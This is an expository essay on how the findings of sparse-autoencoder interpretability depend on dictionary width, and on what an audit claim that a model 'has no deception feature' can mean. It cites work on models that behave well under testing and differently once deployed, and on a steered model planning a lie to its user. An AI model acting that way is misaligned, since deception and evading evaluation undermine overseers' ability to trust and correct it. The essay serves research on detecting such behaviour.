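# Claims that a neural network lacks a safety-relevant feature, when features depend on dictionary size

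## Sparse dictionaries and why a missing feature matters

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings. One of its main methods splits the numbers inside a language model into components that a person can name, such as "French text", "a bug in the code" or "somebody keeping a secret". Researchers usually call these components features, and some of them bear on safety. The list of features depends on the method's settings, particularly on how many components the researcher asks for. This is a problem for any audit that would count it in the model's favour if nothing on the list concerned deception or harmful intent.

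### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A list of $D$ numbers is also a vector in a space of $D$ dimensions, and much of interpretability relies on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the classic illustration from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is near the one for "queen".

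A feature here is a property that the model represents, but the term has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron (one of its computing units). They wrote with the neuron definition in mind but warn against settling on any definition too early. A claim that a model lacks some feature is imprecise for the same reason.

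A layer with $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $D$. Networks seem to use these extra directions to store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

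Storing features in overlapping directions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour, even though neither neighbouring feature is present. A network can tolerate this when features are rare, because two are seldom active at once and a nonlinear step can filter out small false readings. An outside observer has more difficulty, because no single number in the activations shows whether a concept is present, and what can be recovered depends on the tool. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the theory as mainly about how wide a layer must be for features to be recovered, and by which decoder.

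### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small second network used to find these directions. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The version below, with simplified notation, comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

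Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation, a vector of $D$ numbers, and let $F$ be the number of units in the SAE. The encoder computes one number for each unit $i$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation value, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a learned list of $D$ weights, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add them up", $c_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

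$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{b}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean of}\ \Big[\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + a_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)\Big]$$

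where the mean runs over all the activations in the training data and the double bars give the length of a vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second charges for every unit that fires, in proportion to how strongly it fires, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

A latent is a unit of the SAE, with its direction and its activation value. Templeton and colleagues call it a "feature", as many papers do. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms, using "latent" for something that belongs to the SAE rather than to the data. The distinction matters for claims of absence because a model may well represent something for which a given dictionary has no latent.

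A small made-up example shows the machinery at work. Take the activation $\mathbf{x} = (3.5,\ 4.5,\ 0.3)$ and two latents, "French" with direction $(1,0,0)$ and "cooking" with direction $(0,1,0)$. Let the encoder weights equal the directions, let every encoder offset be $-0.5$, and let the decoder constant be zero. Then "French" fires at $3.5 - 0.5 = 3$ and "cooking" at $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$, and if all other latents stay at zero the rebuilt activation is

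$$3\cdot(1,0,0) + 4\cdot(0,1,0) = (3,\ 4,\ 0).$$

The squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.59$ and the penalty is $7\lambda$. A latent pointing in the third direction would compute $0.3 - 0.5$, which ReLU turns into zero, so a weak signal can be present in the activations without appearing in the latents.

### Width, sparsity and splitting

The researcher chooses both the dictionary's width, $F$, which is its number of latents, and $\lambda$ before training. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high $\lambda$ loses information, while a low one lets too many latents fire at once for a person to interpret. Nobody has a ground truth to check the choice against. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token.

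A dictionary's nominal width can also overstate its usable size, because some latents stop firing during training. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents describe nothing, so the number of alive latents is a better measure of what a dictionary can express. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues got better dictionaries by periodically resetting dead latents to match data that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

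A wider dictionary adds new latents and also replaces some general latents with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for San Francisco in their 1-million-latent dictionary. In its place, the 4-million dictionary had two more specific latents, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven.

The loss function is part of the reason, as the French cooking example shows. Suppose a wider dictionary has a spare latent and gives it the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, which has length 1. When this "French cooking" latent fires at 5, it rebuilds the same vector, $(3,4,0)$, for a penalty of $5\lambda$ instead of $7\lambda$. Training therefore favours the compound latent, provided that the two general latents learn not to fire on such text. Leask and colleagues argue more generally that the sparsity penalty pushes large dictionaries towards combinations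 and away from simple elements. A search for "French" that works on one dictionary could find nothing on the other, at least for recipes, even though nothing inside the language model has changed.

### Labels, probes and steering

Training gives each latent a direction but no name. With millions of latents to name, researchers show a language model the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and ask what those passages have in common. Shu and colleagues describe an alternative that lists the words whose output vectors best match the latent's direction. Templeton and colleagues compare an automatic label to a helpful "variable name", which seems about right, since a variable name can also misdescribe what it refers to.

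To check labels, the same team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well the text that activates a latent fits its description. For the four easily interpreted latents they tested this way, strong activations fitted well and weak ones less so. This measures specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires. An auditor who sees a deception-labelled latent stay inactive needs to know its sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept, and partly because a latent may track something narrower than its label suggests. They left the matter to future work. The gap is modest for positive findings, but negative findings depend almost entirely on sensitivity.

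A linear probe, unlike a dictionary, starts from a chosen concept. The researcher gathers labelled examples with and without the concept and trains a classifier to separate them along a single direction in the activations. Each concept needs a new labelled dataset, and a probe can find only the concept it was trained on. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but searching it afterwards takes little, and it can reveal features that nobody predicted. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built quick probes by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret the resulting directions, most of which failed to steer the model. But they used only a handful of examples, and they decline to draw a general conclusion against probing.

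Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs and observing the effect. With a dictionary, this usually means clamping a latent, or holding it at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering provides causal evidence that labels cannot, but what a direction can do when forced may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

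### Three senses of "deception feature"

A team that reports finding a deception feature may mean one of three things. The first is a latent that fires on *text about* deception. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries have several of these, including one for treacherous turns and one for biding time and hiding strength. The passages that activate them are mostly about people, such as a character who has waited years for revenge or a company that turns on its users once it dominates the market. The second is a latent that fires *when the model itself deceives* somebody. The third is a latent that *causes* deception. For example, when Templeton and colleagues clamped a secrecy latent to five times its maximum, the model used a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering, to plan a lie to the user.

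One of their own case studies shows how much these meanings can differ. They asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to comply, although its architecture makes this impossible. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Clamping that latent to twice its maximum made the model more honest, and it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. The latent had no deception label, so an auditor who monitored only latents with "deception" in their labels might easily have missed it.

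The false statement may not have been deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another entity to accomplish some outcome, which excludes plain errors and falsehoods without intent. They contrast a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe with a dog that whines at the door because whining has led to playtime before. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice seems more like the dog. It is also unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character on request is being deceptive in this sense.

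To show that a latent fires when the model deceives, one needs examples that can be confidently labelled deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field currently lacks them. Text about deception is plentiful, but an auditor most wants to monitor deception by the model itself.

### Why auditors want a negative finding

Finding a deception latent, meaning one that fires on text about deception, is very weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Templeton and colleagues point out that any broad sample of human writing includes many stories of betrayal, and they would expect a model trained on it to represent the idea. If such a latent is almost certain to appear in both a trustworthy model and a treacherous one, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and finding it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

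A justified finding that a feature is missing could greatly change a safety assessment. Smith and colleagues are motivated by concern about a model that can detect when it is being tested, behaves well then, and acts differently once deployed. Its behaviour during testing would look much like an honest model's, so evidence from its internals becomes valuable. Templeton and colleagues similarly ask which latents must stay inactive for a model to give advice on weapons of mass destruction, hoping that an answer might support high assurance that it will not.

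Such reassurance comes in two forms, "the model has no such feature" and "the feature was not active during this task". The claim that a model has no representation of deception as a topic is almost certainly false, and a dictionary without a latent for it probably has a gap. The claim of inactivity is more believable, but it depends on the feature's sensitivity, which is hard to measure. A missing latent does not imply missing information. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary with no latent for New York City could still represent it through the combination of a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state. They also warn that different dictionaries might group fine-grained concepts of dishonesty differently, though they had not seen this happen.

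It is also unclear whether a model has a definite set of features for a dictionary to miss. One dictionary may show a single San Francisco latent and another eleven. On one view, the number of San Francisco features in the model depends on how it is decomposed, and so does whether it has a deception feature. Leask and colleagues lend this view some support. They conclude that dictionaries of different sizes offer "varying granularities" and advise choosing the width to suit the task, but they remain unsure whether a uniquely correct set of units exists. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign of something real. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) connects this question to an older dispute in the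 philosophy of science over whether structures exist in nature or people impose them on it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues for the realist side, building on the result that, if the values of the features vary richly enough, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity fits the activations. If real language models satisfy that condition, then "this model has no deception feature" is an ordinary claim about the model, and a dictionary can give the wrong answer.

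## What "the model has no deception feature" can mean

Suppose an auditor trains a dictionary with 16,000 latents on a model's activations, searches it for latents related to deceiving users, and finds none. She reports that the model has no deception feature. A colleague then trains a dictionary with 65,000 latents on the same activations and finds a latent that passes every check the auditor had set. Whether this finding contradicts her report depends on what she meant, and she could have meant at least three things.

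- Dictionary absence: no latent in a named dictionary passes a stated test for the concept. The latents and the test results settle the matter, so anyone who has both can check it.
- Representational absence: no decoder in a stated class can recover the concept from the activations. A decoder is any function that takes activations and guesses whether the concept applies, and linear probes are the simplest class. The truth of the claim depends on what information the activations carry, and in what form.
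- Functional absence: no process in the model does the work that makes the concept a safety concern. For deception, that work would be something like choosing an output because of the false belief it will cause. The truth of the claim depends on what the model computes over some stated range of inputs.

People who read an audit will probably take "the model has no deception feature" as the functional claim. A dictionary search directly supports only the first claim on the list, and that claim doesn't imply either of the others.

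### Where the three come apart

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers read the colour and the shape separately. If, for example, the first entry of the activation is $+1$ for blue and $-1$ for red, and the second is $+1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle, then a blue square is $(1,1)$.

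One dictionary for these activations has latents for blue, red, square and circle, and another has one latent for each of the four objects. Both can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but training favours the second, for the same reason that it favoured the "French cooking" latent. In the second dictionary, the "blue square" and "blue circle" latents each fire on only half of the blue objects (if the shapes are equally common), so the dictionary has no latent for blue if we require one that fires on, say, 90% of blue objects. But a probe that reads the sign of the first entry identifies blue without error, and the later layers depend on that entry. So a feature can be absent from the dictionary without being representationally or functionally absent. Changing the width would not obviously have helped, since both dictionaries have four latents.

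Representational absence does imply absence from the dictionary, so it is the stronger claim. In the SAE described earlier, latent $i$ fires when $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+c_i>0$, which is the form of a linear probe. If no linear probe can match the concept to the test's standard, then no latent in any such dictionary at that layer can either, whatever the width. Representational absence is also much harder to establish, because one badly trained probe can fail where a better one would succeed.

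Even the two together do not give functional absence. Reuse the same four activations with a different meaning. Let the first entry be $+1$ if the model represents some claim as true and $-1$ if it represents it as false. Let the second be $+1$ if the model is about to affirm the claim and $-1$ if it is about to deny it. The model is about to say something it represents as false whenever the signs differ, which picks out two opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates those corners from the other two, so the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. No single latent does better. The next layer, however, can compute the property with two units:

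$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)=|x_1-x_2|$$

This equals 2 when the signs differ and 0 when they agree. Later layers could then use it, for example, to make false statements sound more confident. No latent or linear probe at the layer the auditor searched would have passed a 90% test.

She could also search the next layer, or allow more powerful decoders. A powerful enough decoder could contain a copy of the rest of the model and, given the activations for all the tokens, recover whatever the model goes on to compute. But powerful decoders also recover things that the model never computes, and even linear probes do this. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on the goals of interpretability, gives the example of a vision model with a layer that detects dog heads. Just before that layer, the model already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained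 on this earlier layer will find a "dog detector", even though the layer isn't best understood as having one yet.

The Apollo post describes a more extreme case, in which a model computes a function of two inputs and treats them as independent, but the inputs happen to lie on a complicated curve in all the data. The activations inherit the curve, so an observer can find it there even though the model doesn't use it. Finding a feature in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. A stronger decoder makes a negative result more informative but a positive result less informative.

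### One witness against a universal claim

A claim that a feature is present needs only one example to support it. The auditor's colleague can name his dictionary and the number of the latent, and others can test it. A claim of absence covers every candidate in some class. Write $\mathcal{S}$ for a class of dictionaries and $T(i,C)$ for "latent $i$ passes the test for concept $C$". Then

$$\text{present}:\quad \exists S\in\mathcal{S}\ \ \exists i\in S:\ T(i,C)$$

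$$\text{absent}:\quad \forall S\in\mathcal{S}\ \ \forall i\in S:\ \text{not } T(i,C)$$

How much a feature's absence means depends on which dictionaries $\mathcal{S}$ contains. If it contains only one, absence is easy to establish and means little, because a dictionary with ten latents lacks nearly every concept, and so does a large but badly trained one.

If $\mathcal{S}$ contains every possible dictionary, a claim of absence is false for any concept that a linear probe can read. We can add one latent to any dictionary and copy the probe's weights and threshold into its encoder. The new latent fires exactly when the probe gives a positive result, so it passes the test. Dictionaries built for chosen concepts also have serious uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) works with "supervised feature dictionaries" and recommends them for automating parts of training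 and evaluation.

An informative absence claim therefore needs a class between these extremes. Obvious ways to limit the class are to require that the dictionary was learned without labels, that it reconstructs activations well with few latents, or that its latents pass a causal test. Each constraint shrinks the class, and absence from a smaller class is a weaker claim. An auditor who adopts a constraint therefore needs to argue that it doesn't exclude the way the model actually represents the concept.

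Bounds on reconstruction and sparsity exclude the badly trained dictionary but not the made-to-order latent. If that latent's decoder direction has length zero, it adds nothing to the rebuilt activation or to the penalty $a_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, so the loss doesn't change. Counting how many latents fire wouldn't help much, because a latent that fires on one token in a thousand raises the average count by only 0.001.

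A dictionary can also meet these bounds while missing a real concept. Suppose a concept comes up on one token in 100,000, and a dictionary that misses it loses 10% of the activation's squared length on those tokens. If the tokens are otherwise typical, the average error rises by one millionth of the average squared length. That is too small to notice in a reconstruction score, and deceptive intent in a mostly honest model could easily be that rare.

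Requiring the dictionary to be learned without labels excludes the made-to-order latent. The argument for this rule is that the latents then reflect regularities in the activations instead of the researcher's expectations. But some things a model uses leave no such regularity. The Apollo post describes a hypothetical layer of ten neurons trained to approximate $x^2$. Only one direction in the layer's activation space matters, because the next set of weights uses only that one. An SAE trained on the activations will probably return several other directions and miss it, since the information about which direction matters is in the weights. Anyone who already suspected $x^2$ could find the direction with labelled examples. The no-labels rule therefore seems counterproductive for an audit, because it would let the auditor report an absence that a simple probe could refute. The rule also doesn't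 specify the training text, and the post reports that the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on that text.

A causal test that uses steering is easier to defend. It excludes both the latent with a zero-length direction and the unused curve. But the result depends on which inputs the auditor uses. A process that activates only on a rare trigger may show no effect on ordinary text, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot easily choose better inputs.

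A commenter on the Apollo post doubts that anyone could ever detect a missing concept from weights or activations. That seems too strong, since a short proof shows that every linear probe fails in the four-corner example. But the proof was possible because there were only four activations, all of them known. For a real model, researchers have to generalise from a sample of inputs.

### The hope of a complete list

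The problem of choosing a class would disappear if there were one correct list of features and researchers could obtain it. If a feature were not on the list, an auditor could conclude that the model lacked it. Elhage and colleagues proposed obtaining such a list as a goal in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and thought that being able to enumerate all of its features would be a significant step. In a model without superposition whose features line up with its neurons, listing the neurons would be enough. They therefore called any method that makes enumeration possible a "solution to superposition". Researchers might train models that have no superposition, use a dictionary to extract the features from an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

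Olah points out that machine learning usually deals in averages over some distribution of inputs, but "a model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. He suggests that a complete list of features would help by giving researchers something finite to check. He calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and says that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, though it is very unclear how to capture this formally.

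In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues concede that "there is no deceptive behaviour feature" isn't quite the kind of claim they want to make, since they, like Templeton and colleagues, expect models to represent unsavoury behaviour. They would rather show that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out some task. This is a claim about how the model uses those features, and the list of features is a means of checking it.

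On this view, the auditor and her colleague cannot both have the right list. Either the dictionary with 16,000 latents is incomplete or the extra latent in the larger one is not a proper unit. Leask and colleagues define such a list as a "canonical" set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic (the units don't break down into smaller ones). Their experiments suggest that the sets SAEs find are incomplete and not atomic, but a canonical set could still exist.

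The Apollo post raises a further difficulty with an example in which activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, each for a tiny segment. The model itself might use only 100 directions, coarser than the SAE's over most of the curve but much finer in a few places that matter for its later computations. The SAE could then describe the activations very well even though its latents matched almost none of the model's directions, and changing the dictionary size wouldn't fix this. The post distinguishes "features of the activations" from "features of the model", and suggests defining the latter as the decomposition that makes the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. This definition does refer to something in the model, but nobody has a procedure that reliably finds it. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors agrees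 that these examples are not a conclusive argument against studying activations.

### Perspectivism and Chakravartty's objection

Philosophers of science have long dealt with incompatible descriptions of the same thing. Physicists model water as a continuous fluid to explain waves, and as a collection of particles to explain how a chemical diffuses through it. Ronald Giere's argument in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), as Massimi (2012) summarises it in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes*, starts from observation. Human eyes respond only to some wavelengths, and every scientific instrument likewise responds to a limited range of inputs and shapes its output in its own way. An image of the brain is therefore always an image as produced by a particular method, such as a CT scan or fMRI. Giere extends this to theories and models, and concludes that claims to truth are always relative to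 a perspective.

On the perspectival reading, the auditor's report is short for "according to the dictionary with 16,000 latents, there is no deception feature", and her colleague's is short for "according to the dictionary with 65,000 latents, there is one", so the two reports are consistent. *Inconsistent Ontologies and Incompatible Beliefs*, a set of course notes from Middlebury College, illustrates this kind of reading with a person who stands between two others and so is to the right of one and to the left of the other.

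Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, objects that this kind of relativity is harmless. A controversial perspectivism has to say that people can know *only* facts relative to a perspective, either because other facts are out of reach or because there are no other facts. (Giere told Chakravartty that he preferred something like the former.) Chakravartty argues that neither follows from how instruments work. Detecting only part of a system does not make an instrument's findings relative, since part of the truth is still true. It is more worrying that an instrument shapes its own output, but how a system affects a given instrument is itself a fact about the system, whichever perspective one takes.

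Chakravartty's example is salt, which dissolves in water unless the water is already saturated. Salt has a stable disposition that shows itself in some circumstances and not in others, and nobody concludes that its solubility depends on perspective. Chemistry explains this disposition in terms of molecular forces, though Chakravartty doesn't require such an explanation. Physicists knew that light produces wave-like effects in certain instruments, and this stayed true when their theory of light's nature changed.

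The same treatment works for dictionaries. "Training an SAE with 65,000 latents on these activations, with this penalty and this text, yields a latent that passes the test" is a claim about how the model's activations behave under a procedure. Whether it is true doesn't depend on which dictionary size someone prefers, though it may need the word "usually" because training starts from random numbers. The objection seems even stronger here than in physics, because researchers with access to a model can read every weight and activation directly. At most, the word "feature" is relative. Someone could insist that it only has meaning within a decomposition, in which case "the model has no deception feature" would be incomplete, like "she is on the right".

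The two reports are consistent, but they aren't equally good evidence about the model. If the colleague's latent really tracks deception, the activations contain that information, even though the auditor didn't find it. The same would be true if the *smaller* dictionary had the latent and the larger one didn't. A disagreement between widths is therefore evidence that the model represents deception, provided the latent really tracks it. Larger dictionaries are more likely to contain a latent that passes the test by chance. If an irrelevant latent passes one time in 10,000, a dictionary with 65,000 latents will contain six or seven false positives on average, so the colleague should repeat the test on new examples.

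Massimi accepts much of the objection and applies perspectivism to justification instead of truth. On her account, a fact independent of any perspective makes a scientific belief true, but the belief's justification depends on a perspective. She argues that realists who appeal to the reliability of their instruments risk circularity: they believe in a property because a reliable instrument detected it, and they believe the instrument is reliable because the existence of such properties best explains its success. An auditor can fall into the same circle by trusting a dictionary because its latents look sensible and then trusting the latents because they came from that dictionary. Massimi's form of perspectivism seems the most useful one for claims of absence. It allows that there is a fact about whether the model carries the concept, but makes the justification for any belief about that fact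 depend on the dictionary used in the search.

*Perspectival modeling* (Massimi, 2018) examines how physicists at the Large Hadron Collider rule out possibilities in their search for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones. Even a reduced version of the theory has 19 free parameters, so checking every combination is impossible. The team running the ATLAS detector drew 500 million combinations, called model points, and worked with 310,327 of them, or about 0.06%. It excluded some of these as data came in. In a related search, the team running the CMS detector plotted the possible masses of two of these particles and marked the region in which it had found no evidence for them. Massimi argues that such models describe possibilities, and that excluding possibilities is progress even if all of them are eventually excluded.

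Physicists report a negative result of this sort with the range they searched, and interpretability researchers could similarly report the widths, penalties, layers and training texts they tried. The comparison is limited because physicists can calculate what signal each combination of masses should leave in the detector, so they know what their search could have detected. No comparable theory predicts what a deception feature would look like in a model's activations.

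### Caring only about function

A pragmatist would set aside what the model "really" represents and treat the safety question as whether some process in the model misleads people, with a dictionary as one tool for finding out. Leask and colleagues come close to this view on method, since they advise researchers to choose a dictionary width that suits the task and call the choice subjective.

The pragmatist asks what the latent in the colleague's dictionary does. If reducing it stops the model from misleading users, the auditor's search missed something important, even if her result is true relative to her own dictionary. If changing it has no effect on the model's behavior toward anyone, she may have missed nothing important, though a null result on a few prompts wouldn't settle this.

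The pragmatist has a good case, since even Elhage and colleagues end up with a functional claim. But functional absence is the hardest of the three to check. It is relative to a range of inputs, and the commenter on the Apollo post points out that the same weights might be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. Behaviour during testing can also mislead, so auditors still need to examine the model's internals, where they have to pick a layer, a dictionary and a test for the concept. Functional absence is the claim that matters, as the pragmatist says, but the other two are still needed as evidence for it.

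### Choosing the width that gives the wanted answer

If a finding depends on width and the choice of width is subjective, an auditor who wants a clean result could keep training dictionaries until one of them lacks the unwelcome latent. Suppose the model does have the feature, and each dictionary has a 90% chance of containing a latent that passes the test. With ten dictionaries that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

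$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

An auditor who checks ten dictionaries and reports only the one without a deception feature would say nothing false about that dictionary. Under a stricter rule, she could claim absence only if all ten lacked the feature. If each dictionary had an independent 10% chance of missing a feature the model has, the chance of a false all-clear under this rule would be $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. That figure is far too low to believe, because dictionaries trained on the same activations with the same method probably tend to miss the same things. If they always failed together, the chance would be 10% under either rule, and the other nine dictionaries would add nothing. Varying the training method is therefore likely to help more than adding dictionary sizes.

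A perspectivist accused of permitting this can reply that findings are relative to a dictionary, but some dictionaries suit a question better than others. Chakravartty mentions map projections. Mercator's keeps the shapes of land masses and distorts their relative sizes, while the Peters projection does the reverse. Someone who uses a Mercator map to argue that Africa is small has chosen badly for the question, and other people can show this. Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) builds its case on people's ability to assess claims to knowledge across many perspectives. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book separates two senses of "perspectival". In one, several models represent the same target as having different and often incompatible properties. In the other, the vantage point does not affect the content of the representation. Two dictionaries conflict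 in the first sense only if somebody reads each one as a full inventory of the model. If people read dictionaries as partial views, they can use each one to correct the others, and an auditor who hides nine of the ten prevents this.

This answers the charge of dishonesty fairly well, but it is less help to an honest auditor who wants to know which width to use. The complaint against the Mercator map works because Africa's actual area doesn't depend on the map, and surveyors can measure it. Calling a dictionary unsuitable for detecting deception likewise requires something that doesn't vary with the dictionary, such as a feature known to be in the model or an effect on its behaviour. The perspectivist has to borrow this standard from the realist or the pragmatist. The advice to choose a width that suits the task has the same gap. A researcher trying to find something can tell that a width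 is suitable when the search succeeds, but one trying to show that nothing is there would get the same clean result from a suitable width as from a useless one.

### How finely to divide deception

An auditor also has to choose what $C$ means in the formulas above. Deception includes outright lies, true statements meant to mislead, strategic silence, deliberately poor performance on a test, and perhaps bluffing in a game. She has to decide which of these to look for and how narrowly to define each one.

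Suppose a dictionary has five latents, one for each kind of deception, and the kinds are equally common. Each latent fires on 20% of deceptive cases. If the test requires a latent to fire on 90% of them, all five fail, and the dictionary counts as having no deception latent even though at least one of the five fires in every case. A latent can also be too broad for the concept being tested. A single general deception latent fires on strategic silence, but also on lies and bluffs, so it fails a test for strategic silence in particular. A wider dictionary tends to have narrower latents, which makes it a poor place to look for a broad concept.

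A more lenient test would let several latents pass as a group, but it would have many more candidates to consider. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and more pairs than single latents will match any given set of examples by chance.

A dictionary might also contain latents only for the components of deception. Under the definition Smith and colleagues use, strategic deception involves another entity, a false belief and an outcome that the belief helps to bring about. A model could represent each of these separately and combine them only when it acts, much as the later layers in the Apollo example combine colour and shape only when they need both. The auditor would find latents for other people's beliefs, for falsehood and for goals, which an honest model also needs.

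This second kind of relativity concerns the question, whereas width concerns the instrument. Chakravartty's suggestion for handling it draws on the story of Willie Sutton, a bank robber who, when asked why he robbed banks, supposedly said it was because that's where the money is. This is a good answer if the question was why he robbed banks rather than shops, but a bad one if it was why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Both questions have true answers that don't conflict, and people can tell which one they need once someone states the contrast. An auditor can likewise say whether she found no single latent for deception in general, as opposed to several for particular kinds, or no latent for deception by the model, as opposed to deception in stories. These are different findings, and either could be true of a model without the other.

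## Claude 3 Sonnet: rare concepts that appear only in larger dictionaries

A narrow kind of deception comes up in text less often than deception in general, and rarity strongly affects whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept. The most detailed evidence comes from the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, all with activations from the middle of the model and the same sparsity penalty. Of their roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead. The largest dictionary was therefore 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

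### How the team searched for a concept

The team gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each latent responds to. A human rater then judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part. The explanation "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but replacing "such as" with "especially" would make it barely pass.

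This test is lenient about feature splitting, because a latent that covers only part of a concept still counts. But a suitable latent fails if it ranks sixth on the prompt or has a badly written explanation, so some of the concepts that the team counted as missing may have had latents.

The test considers five latents at any width, so it largely avoids the chance matches that affect searches of a whole wide dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) scored how well latents from vision models matched human annotations of images. Untrained dictionaries scored steadily higher as their width grew from 128 to 4,096 latents.

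### The London boroughs

Wider dictionaries covered more concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and the team found nothing related in the smallest. (Latents can also vanish as width grows, as they do in dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2.)

Even the largest dictionary, the 34M one, had big gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so around 13 had no latent that passed the test.

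Here the dictionary lacks features for something the model plainly knows. The list shows that the knowledge is somewhere in the model, but not that it is present at the layer the team searched. The team concluded that the model contains many more features than they had found. This seems right, because when a prompt names a borough, the activations halfway through the model probably contain some information about it.

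The team could discover the gap because they had an independent way to check what the model knew. Checking is harder for an auditor looking for deception, because a model's denial that it deceives people is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

### The frequency rule

The team compared which concepts had latents with how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Chemical elements that appeared often almost always had latents, and those that appeared rarely did not. The team then measured this relationship for elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with fairly unambiguous one-word names and counted each name only when it had a space on either side, which still gives some false positives for words like "lead".

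The threshold was similar in all four categories. For each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. If $F$ is the width, $q$ is the share of dead latents and $f_{50}$ is the frequency at the 50% point, then approximately

$$f_{50}\approx\frac{1}{A},\qquad A=F(1-q)$$

where $A$ is the number of alive latents. This gives a rough floor for each dictionary. The last column of the table applies the rule to a concept that occurs once in six million tokens, dividing its frequency by the floor.

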